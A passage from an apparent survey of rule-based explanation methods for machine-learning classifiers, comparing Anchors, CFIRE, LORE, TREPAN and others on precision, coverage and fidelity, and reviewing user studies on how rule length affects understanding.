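| Method | Precision requested | Inputs with a rule | Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
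|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.80 | 100% | 1.62 | 0.887 | 23.4% |
| Anchors | 0.90 | 100% | 1.72 | 0.893 | 22.5% |
| Anchors | 0.95 | 100% | 2.66 | 0.930 | 17.4% |
| Tree, depth 3 | 0.80 | 81% | 2.98 | 0.964 | 60.7% |
| Tree, depth 3 | 0.95 | 70% | 2.97 | 0.979 | 69.4% |
| Tree, depth 5 | 0.80 | 92% | 4.17 | 0.967 | 51.1% |
| Tree, depth 5 | 0.95 | 76% | 4.00 | 0.988 | 60.2% |

As expected, raising the precision target for Anchors from 0.80 to 0.95 adds one condition and reduces coverage by a quarter, but average precision falls below both of the stricter targets.

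The tree's rules don't change with the precision target. Its average coverage rises because a stricter target removes inputs in less reliable leaves from the average. At a target of 0.95, the tree of depth three has no rule for 30 of the 100 inputs. Its average coverage of 69% suggests that most of the other 70 have the more common label, since rules for the higher income can't cover nearly as many people. The tree seems to do better than Anchors on both precision and coverage, but a fair comparison would test Anchors on the same 70 inputs.

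The deeper tree yields a rule for more inputs, but each rule has about one more condition and covers fewer people. The two methods' coverage figures may also refer to different populations, because *ReasonX* can take a path's coverage from counts stored in the tree.

### Covering a whole dataset

With a set of rules, one can see how many more rules it takes to cover additional inputs. *CFIRE* presents a method that builds such a set in four steps:

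1. For each input, use a local method such as LIME or KernelSHAP to find the features that matter.
2. Find groups of features that often matter together.
3. For each group and label, draw the smallest box around the relevant inputs, and split it if it contains too many inputs with other labels.
4. Repeatedly add the box that covers the most inputs not yet covered.

These boxes have a limit on every side, so they never extend beyond the data. An anchor such as "income over 40,000" has no upper limit, even if nobody in the data earns more than 200,000.

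The 2025 experiments used 50 neural networks for each of 14 datasets with numerical features and measured how well the rules agreed with the networks on held-out inputs. Precision is calculated only on the inputs that the rules cover, while the F1 score also penalises gaps in coverage. Anchors had a precision target of 0.90 and could use either as many rules as CFIRE or as many as it needed for maximum coverage. The table shows five of the datasets, with the number of rules, precision and F1 score in each cell.

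| Dataset | CFIRE | Anchors, limited | Anchors, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3.3 / 0.92 / 0.88 | 3.3 / 0.98 / 0.70 | 12.9 / 0.97 / 0.93 |
| Home-equity credit | 14.0 / 0.89 / 0.86 | 14.0 / 0.80 / 0.56 | 68.5 / 0.89 / 0.89 |
| Spam emails | 9.2 / 0.90 / 0.87 | 8.7 / 0.70 / 0.45 | 21.7 / 0.76 / 0.76 |
| Dry beans | 34.5 / 0.93 / 0.91 | 34.5 / 0.86 / 0.80 | 64.0 / 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Vehicles | 19.5 / 0.61 / 0.55 | 19.5 / 0.72 / 0.57 | 36.6 / 0.70 / 0.61 |

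Covering more inputs takes more rules, most clearly in the breast cancer data. There, three anchors are right for 98% of the inputs they cover but leave many others without a rule. Adding ten more rules covers most of the remaining inputs and hardly affects precision. Across all the datasets, Anchors needed 2.2 times as many rules on average to reach maximum coverage.

More rules can't fix low precision, however. With no limit on the number of anchors, they covered practically all of the spam data but were right only 76% of the time. Their combined precision was below the 0.90 target on nine of the 14 datasets. Anchors measures precision on inputs it has altered, which could explain part of the shortfall on real inputs.

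For one network that predicts who will donate blood, CFIRE produced two rules and Anchors produced five. CFIRE's rules had a precision of 0.933 but an F1 score of only 0.835, because they didn't cover some people. The Anchors rules scored 0.893 on both measures. Which set is better depends on whether a missing explanation is worse than a wrong one.

The same experiments included CEGA, whose software limits each rule to three conditions. On the seven two-class datasets, its precision ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 and was always below CFIRE's. The paper attributes this to the limit, which it says makes CEGA's boxes too broad, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

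The more rules there are, the more often they can conflict. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeats the 2018 Anchors experiments and looks for anchors with opposite predictions that apply to the same input. The share of these overlaps was often lowest for random forests and highest for logistic regression. This fits the shape of their decision boundaries, which are slanted for logistic regression and made of box edges for forests. But the models that predicted best also tended to have the fewest conflicts, so boundary shape may not be the only cause.

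### Why fidelity scores are hard to compare

In the 2021 benchmark by Bodria and colleagues, LORE looks much more reliable than Anchors on the German credit data, with a fidelity of about 0.98 compared with 0.62 to 0.80. On the Adult data, both methods scored about 0.98. These figures are averages over 50 test inputs for each black box.

For methods that train a local surrogate, Bodria and colleagues measure fidelity on the generated neighbours used to train the surrogate. LORE's fidelity score therefore measures how well its tree fits its own training data. LORE also had high fidelity on its neighbours in Rasouli and Yu's 2020 comparison, but its rules were less precise than anchors on real inputs.

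*ProfileXAI* (2025) compares Anchors with LIME and SHAP on infidelity, which usually measures how badly a set of feature weights predicts changes in the model's output. LIME had the lowest infidelity, at about 0.08 to 0.30, and used four or five features. Anchors used three or four of the 13 or 16 available, and SHAP used about eight. An anchor has no weights, so this comparison is more informative about length than about faithfulness.

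A score for covered inputs also needs a coverage figure. In Tekin's 2026 benchmark, Anchors had high fidelity on the inputs it covered, but it predicted correctly for only about 22% of all inputs. The surrogate trees had lower fidelity but gave a prediction for every input.

### What length costs the reader

Longer explanations generally take more time to use. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 study of 100 people by Narayanan and colleagues. Larger explanations, repeated variables and additional concepts slowed participants down and made them less satisfied. Lage and colleagues found similar effects in three tasks. According to *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), rule size and repeated terms influenced participants' speed, accuracy and confidence.

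A staircase that approximates a slanted boundary repeatedly tests the same two continuous features with different cut-points. Given the finding about repetition, such an explanation may be harder to use than one with the same number of conditions on different features.

The arrangement of rules also affects how easily people understand them. *Visualizing Rule Sets* describes a comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people interpreted independent if-then rules faster and more accurately than an if-then-else list. A rule in a list applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so the reader has to keep track of them. This favors a set of anchors, as long as they don't contradict each other.

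People also tend to prefer shorter explanations. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) reports a study in which 130 people compared explanations of a meeting schedule. Half compared explanations of lengths two and three, and the other half compared lengths two and four. Participants preferred the shorter explanation, and the preference was much stronger in the second group. But the study used a single invented scheduling scenario, and its explanations were not classifier rules.

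People can nevertheless find longer rules more plausible, as participants did on two datasets in the experiments of *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), possibly because they misunderstood "and". A discount for "students and pensioners" covers anyone in either group, so someone who reads a rule this way will think that each extra condition makes it apply to more cases. The researchers repeated the test with people who had recognised that a rule with mutually exclusive conditions can never apply. On a dataset about mushrooms, even these participants found longer rules more plausible.

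Readers may trust a narrow rule more because its many conditions look like extra evidence. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that rule-based explanations often made people rely more on a system's predictions, including incorrect ones.

A small study of fuzzy rules shows that a longer explanation can do little to help people notice errors. For *A User Study on the Utility of Context-aware Explanations* (2024), Fernández, Gámez and colleagues asked 26 researchers whether a fuzzy decision tree had classified beers correctly. Half received a short explanation based on colour, bitterness and strength. The others were also told which of these values were usual or unusual for the predicted style.

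The longer explanations increased the average time per task from 51 to 76 seconds. The tree was wrong in two tasks. Of the 13 people with longer explanations, two recognised the error in one task and three in the other, compared with one person per task in the other group. Eight of 13 people in each group accepted the wrong answer in both tasks. The difference between the groups is too small to establish a benefit. Both groups saw fuzzy conditions, so the study can't show whether these are easier to use than thresholds.

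### Choosing what to give up

The right method depends on which kind of failure does the least harm. A loan officer who wants to know whether the next applicant will get the same answer can manage without a rule in some cases, but needs to trust the rules that do apply. Anchors suits this use, especially if the officer checks its precision on real applicants. Sufficient Rules are a good alternative if the black box is a random forest.

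A TREPAN tree is more suitable for an auditor who has to describe how a lender treats all applicants, provided the auditor checks the fidelity of each leaf. RuleFit is better for an analyst who wants to reproduce the score itself and is comfortable adding up weights. LORE suits an applicant who asks what could change the decision, as long as someone queries the black box to confirm each suggestion. If even one exception would be unacceptable and the model's internals are available, inflated explanations can guarantee that there are none, but their rules are often long.

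| Method | Fixed in advance | Left free | Where the loss on continuous features appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | Full coverage and a maximum tree size | Fidelity of each leaf | Many leaves, or errors near the boundary once the tree reaches its maximum size |
| RuleFit | A weighted sum of rules and linear terms | Number of terms and overlap between rules | Many weighted rules wherever the linear terms fit poorly |
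| Anchors | Average precision and the available cut-points | Coverage and length | Low coverage, and long rules when many features each contribute a little |
| LORE | Number of generated neighbours | Precision and coverage on real inputs | Local errors, because a cut-point that separates the neighbours can be wrong for real inputs |
| Sufficient Rules | Minimum precision at every point in the box | Coverage and length | Low coverage, and errors if the forest approximates the black box poorly |
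| Inflated explanations | No exceptions in the box | Coverage and length | Narrow boxes with many conditions |
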